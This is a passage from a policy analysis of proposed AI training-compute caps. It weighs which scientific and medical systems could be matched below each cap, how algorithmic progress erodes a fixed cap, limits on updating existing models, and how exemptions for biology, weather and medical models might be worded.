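That is one fifty-thousandth of the lowest training cap. The hardest results took more compute. OpenAI says that its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, released in October, didn't come from the standard procedure. But for most of the problems, the unusual requirement was a model trained with a large amount of compute, and running that model took little.

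### Whether more attempts can replace a better model

Under a training cap, mathematicians could still run a smaller model for much longer. This could work well because Lean can reject wrong proofs automatically. If a small model has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts. If the model uses 21 billion parameters per token and writes 20 million tokens per attempt, all 3,000 attempts would take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost a few thousand dollars at MIRI's favourable prices.

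FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, found new mathematical constructions using small language models. It required millions of suggestions from them, compared with thousands for AlphaEvolve. Its developers saw no benefit from larger models, but it could change only 10 to 20 lines of code at a time, which left little for a better model to improve.

The calculation fails if the small model has almost no chance of finding the necessary idea. That may be what happened with the Nikodym sets. Long proofs are especially difficult because every step must be right. If a proof needs 20 separate ideas and the model has a 50% chance of finding each, about one attempt in a million succeeds. Checking and saving partial results would improve those odds, but only if the model can divide the problem into suitable steps.

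No published experiment tests this on the 2026 problems. Anyone could easily run one by giving the 372 problems to an open model trained with less than 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, though they would need to keep the model from seeing the published proofs. The nearest evidence is Magic's test with competition problems, on which its larger model did well but not as well as GPT-6 Astra. Competition problems have known solutions of a few pages, so a good score on them doesn't imply that a model can do research.

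An example from physics depends more on long calculation. The physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve a problem in his former field that seemed to require too much computation. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) recounts that a month later Claude had calculated a nine-loop amplitude, which describes how particles scatter in a simplified theory. A smaller model with good software might manage such calculations sooner than it could find an original proof, but this too is untested.

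### Clinical assistants

The best-known controlled study of an AI doctor used a model that would be allowed under a training cap of 10^25 FLOP. The system, Google's AMIE, interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 cases. Each actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

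This version of AMIE used PaLM 2, Google's main general model of 2023. According to press reports, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The comparison with doctors favoured AMIE somewhat, since doctors rarely interview patients by typing. But the study is strong evidence that a model of this size can take a medical history and reason about it.

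A better general model does help. A later version of AMIE, which can also interpret images, used Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Google replaced this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of simulated cases in which the right diagnosis was among the top three rose from 59% to 65%. This improvement is smaller than the differences that come from how people use these systems.

Bean and colleagues measured one such difference in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better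 than the control group, and many of them left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The Llama 3 model had 70 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would also be allowed under a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

Access to a language model doesn't necessarily improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored considerably higher than both groups.

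The largest study in real clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), had a better result. It covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians used AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that runs in the background and warns them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI took part in the research, so an independent replication would be valuable.

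A training compute cap of 10^25 FLOP would prohibit GPT-4o, but smaller models now do well on medical tests. MedQA has multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and scores a model's replies against criteria that doctors wrote. MedGemma is Google's family of open medical models, and Med-PaLM 2 is an earlier medical version of PaLM 2.

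| Model | Training FLOP of the general model | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | 7 × 10^24 | 86.5% | no score |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters (2025) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 87.7% | no score |
| MedGemma, 4 billion parameters (2025) | 10^23 | 64.4% | no score |
| GPT-4o (2024) | over 10^25 (estimate) | no score | 32% |
| o3 (2025) | undisclosed | no score | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | no score | 58% |
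| gpt-oss-20B (2025) | just over 5 × 10^23 | no score | 43% |

The last row matters most for the lowest cap. On HealthBench, gpt-oss-20B beat the model behind the Nairobi tool by 11 points with less than a twentieth of the estimated compute. It scored well below o3, and only about a third as high as o3 on the hardest questions. It may also owe some of its ability to larger OpenAI models. The smaller MedGemma did much worse than the larger one on MedQA, but it used only a tenth of the compute the lowest cap allows.

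Exam scores and graded conversations can't show that a tool is safe in a clinic. The study by Bean and colleagues shows that a model can do very well on its own and still fail to help people. A hospital that wanted to replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-20B would need a new trial. But the test results make it plausible that a tool like AI Consult could work under a cap of 10^24.

### Which systems have a substitute below the cap

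In this table, "shown" means that someone has obtained a comparable result from a model trained with less compute than the cap. "Plausible" means that the only evidence for a substitute is indirect, such as test scores or success on easier problems. "Unsupported" means that there isn't even good indirect evidence. The verdicts are based on the compute used to train the model itself, excluding any used to train a teacher model.

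| System or result | General model | Substitute under 10^24 | Substitute under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, circle packing and similar problems | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | plausible | shown |
| AlphaEvolve, hardest constructions | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | unsupported | plausible |
| AI co-scientist | Gemini 2.0 | unsupported | plausible |
| Virtual Lab | GPT-4o | plausible | plausible |
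| Brain-cell analysis | GPT-Rosalind | unsupported | unsupported |
| Mathematics results of late 2026 | internal OpenAI and Claude models | unsupported | unsupported |
| AMIE, first version | PaLM 2 | plausible | shown |
| AI Consult | GPT-4o | plausible | plausible |

AlphaEvolve's hardest constructions and the co-scientist are rated "plausible" under 10^25 because the models they used are old. Gemini 2.0 dates from the winter of 2024–25, and a developer could probably train a better model than Gemini 2.0 under that cap today.

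The mathematics results are too recent for the same argument. A cap of 10^26 might have allowed some of them, given how little compute Anthropic says most of its released models used, and a cap of 10^27 would probably have allowed more. But there are no training compute figures for the internal models, so even the loosest cap might have blocked some of the results.

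## Whether assistants would stay at today's level

A cap that blocks a system this year might allow an equally good one a few years later, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Users might also keep the assistants they already have. Some proposals leave research on training methods unrestricted while one restricts it, and the proposals also differ in how they treat existing models.

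### What each proposal would do to assistants

Scher and colleagues propose combining a low cap with restrictions on research, while letting people keep using every existing model. Assistants would stay close to the level they had reached when the treaty began. MIRI considered whether its threshold should aim to prevent superintelligence or to stop AI from advancing past the current frontier at all. It chose the first aim, but deliberately set the threshold below the frontier as a precaution.

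Aguirre doesn't restrict research, so developers could keep improving assistants under his cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't restrict it either, but they would lower the threshold when new methods make smaller runs more capable. Under *A Narrow Path*, people could look for better methods, but mostly without help from AI. Miotti's 2023 treaty would let research continue but outlaw existing models above 10^24 FLOP. Users would have to switch to the best model that developers could train under that cap, which might be up to two years behind today's best. Assistants would then gradually return to today's level.

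| Proposal | Research on training methods | Existing models above the cap | Likely course for assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | restricts it | keeps them | near today's level |
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | leaves it open | bans them | a drop, then recovery |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | leaves it open, tightens the cap in response | unclear | little growth |
| *A Narrow Path* | bars most help from AI | none known | slower growth |
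| Aguirre | leaves it open | none known | continued growth |

### Updating an existing model

An assistant from 2026 won't know about a drug that regulators approve in 2029, and its users will keep finding faults in it. The treaty draft limits further training of such a model to 10^23 FLOP. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, the usual formula gives:

10^23 / (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 450 billion tokens

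Accounting for attention would lower this to about 400 billion tokens. Either figure is around 3% of the text that DeepSeek-V3 first trained on. Models with more active parameters could learn from less text.

| Active parameters | Tokens without permission (10^22 FLOP) | Tokens at the post-training limit (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 330 billion | 3.3 trillion |
| 37 billion | 45 billion | 450 billion |
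| 200 billion | 8 billion | 83 billion |
| 500 billion | 3 billion | 33 billion |

Training on 450 billion tokens is plenty to refresh a model's knowledge. That would cover 450 million news articles of 1,000 tokens each, or 45 million scientific papers of 10,000 tokens, which is several times what the world's journals publish in a year. A developer couldn't use all of the tokens for new material, because a network trained only on new text tends to lose some of its earlier knowledge. Training also usually has to include a fact several times, in different words, before the network can recall it reliably. But even if half the tokens were old text and each new document appeared in five versions, the rest would cover 45 million news articles. The largest models could train on less than a tenth as much new material and would have to rely more on web search.

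Teaching an existing model a new language also looks feasible under the limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that the web text used for most of the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 came to only about 9 billion tokens. The limit allows 50 times as much for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, which wouldn't start from scratch because it has already been trained on other languages. For most of the world's smaller languages, developers would run out of text long before they reached the compute limit.

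Fixing a model's faults can take even less compute. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training, or about 7 × 10^21 FLOP if its chips ran as fast as in the main training run. That is a fourteenth of the limit and would need no permission. Magic's reinforcement learning, which took its larger model above 90% on a mathematics contest, used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. So a developer could redo a model's whole post-training to make it more honest or harder to misuse, for example, and stay within the rules.

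It is less clear how much more capable a developer could make an old model. The news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's index of capability. Their base models predicted text almost equally well, so most of the improvement probably came from post-training. Nobody has published how much compute that post-training took, and frontier developers now use far more reinforcement learning than Magic did. Under the limit, a model with 37 billion active parameters could generate and train on about 340 billion tokens of its own attempts, or 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. That is enough for substantial reinforcement learning, though perhaps not for everything a frontier developer would want.

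Some upgrades to old models would exceed the treaty's compute cap. DeepSeek used 119,000 chip-hours to teach V3 to handle longer inputs. If the chips ran at the same speed as before, this took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so giving an old model the same upgrade in one run would be illegal.

Runs above 10^22 FLOP would also be limited to techniques on the agency's approved list. MIRI expects this list to contain methods that existed before the agreement, and would treat later ones as violations of the research restrictions. Developers could not use a safety technique invented afterwards in these runs until the agency added it to the list.

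### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Researchers measure a gain by working out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model's performance, then dividing that by the compute the new model used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP performs as well as 2025 methods would have with 10^26 FLOP, a gain of about 3.3-fold.

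The threefold yearly figure in the treaty draft comes from an analysis of language models by Ho and colleagues (2024). It is an average, and actual progress comes partly in jumps. Scher and colleagues note that Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold saving to one invention, the transformer, which equals nearly two years of average progress.

Some more recent estimates are faster and others slower. MIRI says newer data show a much faster trend, and Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year. Patel and Han found slower progress in an experiment with small models. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain.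 These gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

That figure is probably too low for the leading companies. It covers only public methods and only the first stage of training, so it leaves out the large gains from reinforcement learning. Patel and Han also think their experiment undervalues model design, because many new designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. Data quality may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for mediocre text.

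This is part of a wider dispute about how much of the measured gain depends on scale. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A company whose training runs keep growing will see the larger reduction and credit it to the algorithm, even though it also depended on the extra compute.

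A cap removes the extra compute, so a fairer test is to train models with the new methods at the old scale. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP match the 2025 methods with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain shrinks from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Davidson is writing about a different case, in which AI takes over AI research while the number of chips stays roughly constant, and he concludes that the correction is small if companies measure progress every few months. The correction could be larger for a cap of 10^24, because developers chose many recent methods for training runs hundreds of times that size.

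### METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss

Figures that Pachocki published in November 2026 suggest that progress has sped up, at least at OpenAI. They give the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 base models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

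Algorithmic efficiency is not necessarily growing seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer trains a larger model on more text. Outsiders can't separate the two effects without knowing each model's training compute.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a plain explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research, along with its much larger stock of chips, within a few months. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss had indeed barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is a one-off. A cap would have blocked some of it, because some of it came from larger runs.

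The shape of the curve might also be partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility of a measurement error, which the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts. Techkoll reports from an update to METR's analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

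Indexes of finished models' capabilities show no matching break in early 2026, though they had sped up before then. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models that reason at length before answering. The METR figures therefore make a rate above threefold more believable for 2026, but they don't provide a specific rate to use in a forecast.

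### When today's capability would fit under each cap

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor each year, the waiting time is:

years = log(compute needed today / cap) / log(yearly factor)

Grok 4's training took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any run with a public estimate. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, such a model would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP after log(500) / log(3) ≈ 5.7 years. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would already allow Grok 4's training run.

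| Yearly fall in compute needed | Under 10^26 | Under 10^25 | Under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han's small models) | 2.5 years | 6.1 years | 9.7 years |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold (rumoured) | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| No fall (research halted) | never | never | never |

The wait depends almost as much on the starting point as on the rate. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the wait at the threefold rate is 4.2 years under the lowest cap and 2.1 years under the 10^25 cap. But some of the best current models have no public estimate of training compute. If one of them took 5 × 10^27 FLOP, matching it under the lowest cap would take 7.8 years.

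A cap might also change how fast methods improve. Developers who couldn't gain capability through larger runs would have more reason to look for better methods, but they couldn't test the ones that only help at large scale. A cap would hinder research on data least. Each of Patel and Han's runs used at most a thousandth of the compute at which the treaty draft requires approval, so similar experiments could continue under any of the caps unless a separate rule forbade them.

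Even under a ban, some research would probably continue in secret. If that work cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 each year, a system as capable as Grok 4 could be trained under the lowest cap after about 24 years. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades, so this could happen before it ends.

### Improvements that need no training

Assistants can also get better without any change to their parameters, and the treaty draft does not rule this out. Hooker cites 5- to 20-fold gains for some techniques that work this way, which would correspond to 1.5 to 2.7 years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

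The simplest method is to use more computation per question. This was enough for ThetaEvolve's small model to beat AlphaEvolve at circle packing without further training. A cap would also free up chips for this, because developers could no longer use them for the largest training runs.

In medicine, better software around the model could matter more than a better model. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using the models did far worse than the models alone. A program that asked users better questions might close much of that gap. Software did help in the Nairobi clinics, where users of the tool, which ran on a model from 2024, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors.

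These gains are limited, partly because current assistants already reason at length, search the web and run code, so users have had some of the benefit. Extra attempts help most where a computer can check the answer. Models may also learn during training how to make good use of a long answer. According to Techkoll, researchers at METR suggest this as a possible reason why capability scores and pretraining loss have diverged. If they are right, an old model would soon stop benefiting from extra computation unless its developer gave it more reinforcement learning.

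### How progress weakens a fixed cap

Better methods would help anyone trying to build superintelligence under a fixed cap as much as they would help people who want a better assistant. If these methods make training three times as efficient each year, then after 6.3 years a run at the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, would produce as capable a system as a run at the loosest, 10^27 FLOP, does now.

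Enforcement would get harder too. Scher and colleagues warn that the size of chip cluster inspectors need to monitor would shrink threefold each year, until ordinary computers became dangerous. The graphics card in Aguirre's example performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year at full speed. At that rate of shrinkage, in a little over four years, a year of training on the same card could produce a model as good as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. Inspectors could not watch every gaming computer, and the drafters don't think they should.

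Steady progress gives governments warning, so they could respond. The drafters worry more about another jump like the transformer, which might come without warning, or about an approach to AI that needs much less compute than neural networks. They also worry about AI systems that can do AI research, which MIRI thinks are plausible within a couple of years. Patel and Han relay the view that such systems could automate work like improving training data, because they can test each idea by training a model and looking at its score.

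Aguirre can tolerate more of this erosion because his cap is only a backstop to strict liability. Under his proposal, users would get better assistants each year, but they would also increasingly depend on liability law to keep dangerous ones from being built. Liability after the fact would do little for someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. They would have to preserve a cap by restricting the research or repeatedly lowering the limit.

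### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think it is necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. The approved list of techniques would also help, because if inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a training run, they would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

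The drafters want the restrictions to be narrow and to leave safe specialised AI alone, but this could be hard because different fields share methods. For example, Subramanian and colleagues' weather model is a fairly standard transformer, and a better transformer for weather might also be a better one for language. The draft's definition of frontier methods covers data curation and data generation as well as network design. It needs to include data if Patel and Han are right that data has brought most of the gains. But filtering text is routine work for anyone who trains a model, and a small filtering experiment looks much like a small legal training run. Inspectors would find it easier to detect new network designs in large runs than a better way to choose web pages.

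### Lowering the cap

The treaty draft lets the agency change its thresholds. The agency's director could do so immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

The agency would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year to cancel a threefold yearly gain. New general assistants would then stay at about the same level. The cuts would limit specialised models more, unless their methods improved just as quickly. The table applies this schedule to the estimates for current models.

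| Years after the start | Cap (FLOP) | Models whose training would newly exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | Evo 2, ESM3 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | xTrimoPGLM |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | ESMC, and ESMFold2 if ESMC counts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | AlphaFold 3, finest version of NeuralGCM |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | AIFS-CRPS, Wayve's GAIA-1 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | Aurora, first version of AIFS |

People could keep using these models, but training replacements would be illegal. Some replacements would eventually need less compute. Sonny-ENS already makes good weather forecasts after training with only 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The evidence is less encouraging for protein models, because ESMC improved with every increase in compute that Biohub tried. A cap that falls because of progress in chatbots would therefore gradually rule out models that a fixed cap was meant to allow.

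Pachocki has proposed a measure that wouldn't need lowering every year. Developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A developer with a better algorithm would reach the limit sooner rather than avoid it. One METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers this much better than limiting compute alone because so much of recent progress comes from efficiency.

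But a limit on loss has its own gaps. MIRI points out that a loss figure is not meaningful until someone relates it to what a model can do in the real world, which is notoriously hard. Developers measure loss on different private texts, so their figures aren't comparable. oaoage also reports Anthropic's warning that a developer could shift its figure by changing how it trains or how it formats the test. Such a limit also ignores reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers who had reached the limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and the much more capable o3 as almost the same.

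## Writing exemptions for scientific and medical models

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid training Evo 2 or ESM3 again, and a cap that fell every year would eventually block weather models too. Exemptions could keep such models legal without raising the limit for everyone. They look workable for models of DNA, proteins or weather, because an inspector can see from the training data that the model won't become a general assistant. Medical assistants are harder to exempt, because most are general models with some extra training. Exempting biology models also carries a risk, because a model that is useless as an assistant can still help someone make a dangerous virus.

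### Exempting a field

The simplest exemption clause lists the exempt fields, and Article IV of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this. It lets the treaty's technical body authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Exempt runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an exemption could mean that inspectors approve them unless they find a reason to refuse. The United States and China could each veto any exemption.

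The draft doesn't define "medical technology". The term clearly covers software for finding cancer in mammograms, but it's less clear whether it covers Evo 2, which scientists have used to study both breast-cancer genes and livestock. Article VIII, which restricts research, lists more applications that the drafters want to encourage, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Article IV names none of these, so a large climate model would need the director-general to consider it safe.

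A clause that exempts models by field can also cover too many of them, because a model's field is a poor guide to what else it can do. A company could train a general model with 10^26 FLOP, sell it only to hospitals and call it medical technology. An inspector could check the company's customers, funding and staff before training, but these could all be genuinely medical even if the model was general.

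### The stricter rule for biology

President Biden's 2023 executive order, the best-known rule to single out a scientific field, was stricter for that field. It set the reporting threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government about their cybersecurity, their management of other risks, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that the order also made biological threats a focus of testing for AI models in general.

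Biology models raise concern because they are dual-use, meaning the same ability can help or harm. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives the example of a model that reads a virus's genetic sequence and predicts how easily the virus spreads or whether it resists drugs. This would help a vaccine developer, but also someone trying to make the virus worse. Aguirre makes a similar point about chemistry in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his book *Keep The Future Human*. A criminal who wants a new chemical weapon now has to recruit a team of chemists, and a capable tool could remove that obstacle. Aguirre therefore thinks an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and can't act by itself.

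In early 2024, Epoch AI found one biology model, xTrimoPGLM, at six times the 10^23 threshold. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Later models above it include ESM3, ESMC and the large version of Evo 2. A month before Evo 2 came out, President Trump revoked the order that set the threshold. Aguirre has called for a replacement order with stronger reporting requirements.

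The threshold was a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI suspects that compute matters even less for misuse than it does for biology models in general, which are usually limited more by data than by compute. Most of the models it surveyed are small, and 38 were trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A small model trained on human viruses could easily be more dangerous than a large one trained on plants, yet the order would not have covered it.

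Only 3.2% of the models in the survey have any documented safeguard against misuse, and over half of those are frontier language models. The developers of Evo 2 and of the downloadable version of ESM3 left certain viruses and other pathogens out of the training data. But anyone who downloads a model can train it further on the missing sequences. The treaty draft would probably not stop this, since adapting Evo 2 to design viruses that attack bacteria took too little compute to need permission. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, adds that all organisms share ancestry, so a model might learn something about the missing viruses from other species, though nobody knows how much.

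An exemption for biology models therefore needs its own condition. Inspectors could search the training data for viruses that infect people, and require a stricter review if they find any. Most researchers would lose little by leaving these viruses out. In UniProtKB, a major protein database, only about 2% of sequences come from viruses of any kind. The loss would be serious for vaccine researchers, so they would need a way to get permission to include them, perhaps by keeping the finished model on secure computers.

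### Exempting by training data

A clause could exempt any model trained almost entirely on biological sequences, weather records or other measurements. It would cover Evo 2, ESM3 and all the weather models, but not chatbots. It would also exclude some useful tools that need text or general images, such as systems that draft radiology reports and most of the leading robot models.

The 2023 order shows how poor wording can weaken such a clause. It set a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological data but didn't define "primarily". If the word meant more than half, a model could be trained on every known protein sequence and still count as non-biological. Epoch AI estimates that all known protein sequences come to about 1.4 trillion tokens, while a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around ten trillion. Meta's Galactica, a scientific language model from 2022,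 was trained partly on biological databases and used more than 10^23 FLOP, but the lower threshold probably wouldn't have applied because most of its training data was text.

If an exemption used the same word, it would have the opposite fault. A developer could take 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text, add 9 trillion letters of DNA and claim to have a biology model. Lowering the permitted share of text helps, but a small share of a very large run can still be a lot of text. The clause therefore also needs a limit on the whole run. Each token takes about the same amount of compute, so the limit can be chosen as follows:

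limit for exempt runs = ordinary cap / permitted share of text

If the ordinary cap were 10^24 FLOP and exempt runs could use up to 10% of their compute on text, those runs could be allowed up to 10^25 FLOP in total without exceeding the ordinary cap on text. This would leave room for a successor to Evo 2 with over four times its compute. The calculation assumes that training on DNA doesn't make a model much better at language, which seems likely but would be worth testing.

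The share has to count repeated use of the same data. If text makes up 1% of the files, but the model trains on it 100 times and on everything else once, text accounts for about half of the training.

This is the easiest exemption criterion to check before training, because Article IV already requires developers to show inspectors all their data and code. Scanning all the data is better than sampling it, and quite practical. Evo 2's dataset has 8.8 trillion letters, which a computer reading a billion letters a second could get through in less than three hours. A small sample could miss a lot of text. If an inspector examines 3,000 random passages and finds no text, they can be 95% confident that text makes up less than 0.1% of the data, but 0.1% of Evo 2's training data is about 9 billion tokens, as much web text as OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

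Someone determined to cheat could disguise text as DNA. DNA has four letters, so a run of four can represent 256 characters, more than enough for English. Inspectors could catch most disguised text by comparing the sequences with public archives, since it wouldn't match any recorded sequence. Private data would need closer examination.

### Exempting models without general abilities

The caps are meant to stop general intelligence, so a clause could exempt models that don't have it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) show how this might work. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But it doesn't count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well.

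The guidelines give eight examples of models that would fall outside the rules despite using 10^24 FLOP. They include models that transcribe speech, repair damaged images, play chess, compose music, or simulate the weather or other physical systems. None of the eight is a biology or medical model, but Evo 2 should also fall outside the rules because it generates DNA and can't hold a conversation. The EU's extra duties above 10^25 FLOP apply only to general-purpose models, so they wouldn't affect even a very large weather model. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

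The Commission can decide much of this after a model exists, but an inspector enforcing a ban has to decide beforehand, when there is nothing to test. The design helps in easy cases, since a network that outputs only temperatures and wind speeds can't write an essay. In harder cases, the developer could train a few small versions, measure their general abilities and extrapolate. Inspectors could then request copies of the full model during training under Article IV, test them, and stop the run if the model looks too general. The developer would risk losing most of the money already spent.

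Aguirre grades models by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sets stricter requirements for models that are strong in more of them. A model counts as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

| Tier | Strong in | Requirement before training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | none of the three | none | a simple spam filter |
| RT-1 | one | none | AlphaFold, GPT-4 |
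| RT-2 | two | register with a national authority | MuZero, which learns games without being told the rules |
| RT-3 | all three | get approval for a safety and security plan | none given |
| RT-4 | exceeds 10^27 FLOP or the speed limit | prohibited | none given |

Most of the examples follow from Aguirre's lists of systems that have or lack each property. AlphaFold and GPT-4 are in the same tier because AlphaFold is expert but narrow, while GPT-4 is general but, in his view, below expert level. (GPT-4 would have to be registered anyway, because it used more than 10^25 FLOP.) The scheme shares the Commission's timing problem, since a developer must know a system's tier before training it to know which rules apply. Aguirre also warns that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others.

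His proposal exempts no model from the cap. A narrow model can be exempt from strict liability for harm, but the limit of 10^27 FLOP applies to "any AI model output". The lack of an exemption has little effect for now, because Evo 2 used less than 1/400 of that amount.

### Exempting by intended use

A clause could instead exempt models that their developers intend for a specific purpose, such as finding tumours. Both proposals combine purpose with other tests. Article VIII leaves research on specific applications unrestricted if it doesn't advance general abilities. Aguirre counts a model as narrow if it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks and its developers designed and trained it for those tasks.

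An exemption based only on a developer's stated intention would let too many models through, since anyone can state a good one. It would also exclude models that are useful because they have no fixed purpose. Scientists have used ESM-2 as the base for 58 of the models in Epoch AI's survey, and its developers couldn't have listed all those uses in an application. The survey classes Evo 2 and ESM3 as "general-purpose", as it does frontier language models. An official who took that label literally would refuse to exempt the two models that most need it.

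An inspector could read the developer's plans and contracts before training, but anyone with a copy of the trained model could later use it for something else. A condition on use would therefore work only if the developer kept the model on its own servers or inspectors supervised the copies. That restriction would be reasonable for a hospital tool but a large loss for university laboratories that depend on downloading and adapting open models.

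### Licensing each run

The last option is to let officials decide each case. They can license any model they find safe, including kinds that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. But the result depends on the officials, because Article IV doesn't say what makes an activity safe or how much evidence a developer must provide. One director-general could approve a cancer model, and the next could refuse its successor.

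The veto adds a political risk. American officials might block a Chinese drug company's model for commercial reasons, or Chinese officials might block an American one. But rivalry between the two governments also makes abuse of the exemption less likely, because each has a strong motive to notice if the other is passing off a general model as a medical one.

Reviewers would receive few applications at first, because only two of the published specialised models covered above clearly exceed 10^24 FLOP. They could spend weeks on each. More models fall between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where presumed approval would save a lot of time. If the cap fell by two-thirds each year, the number of applications would grow steadily.

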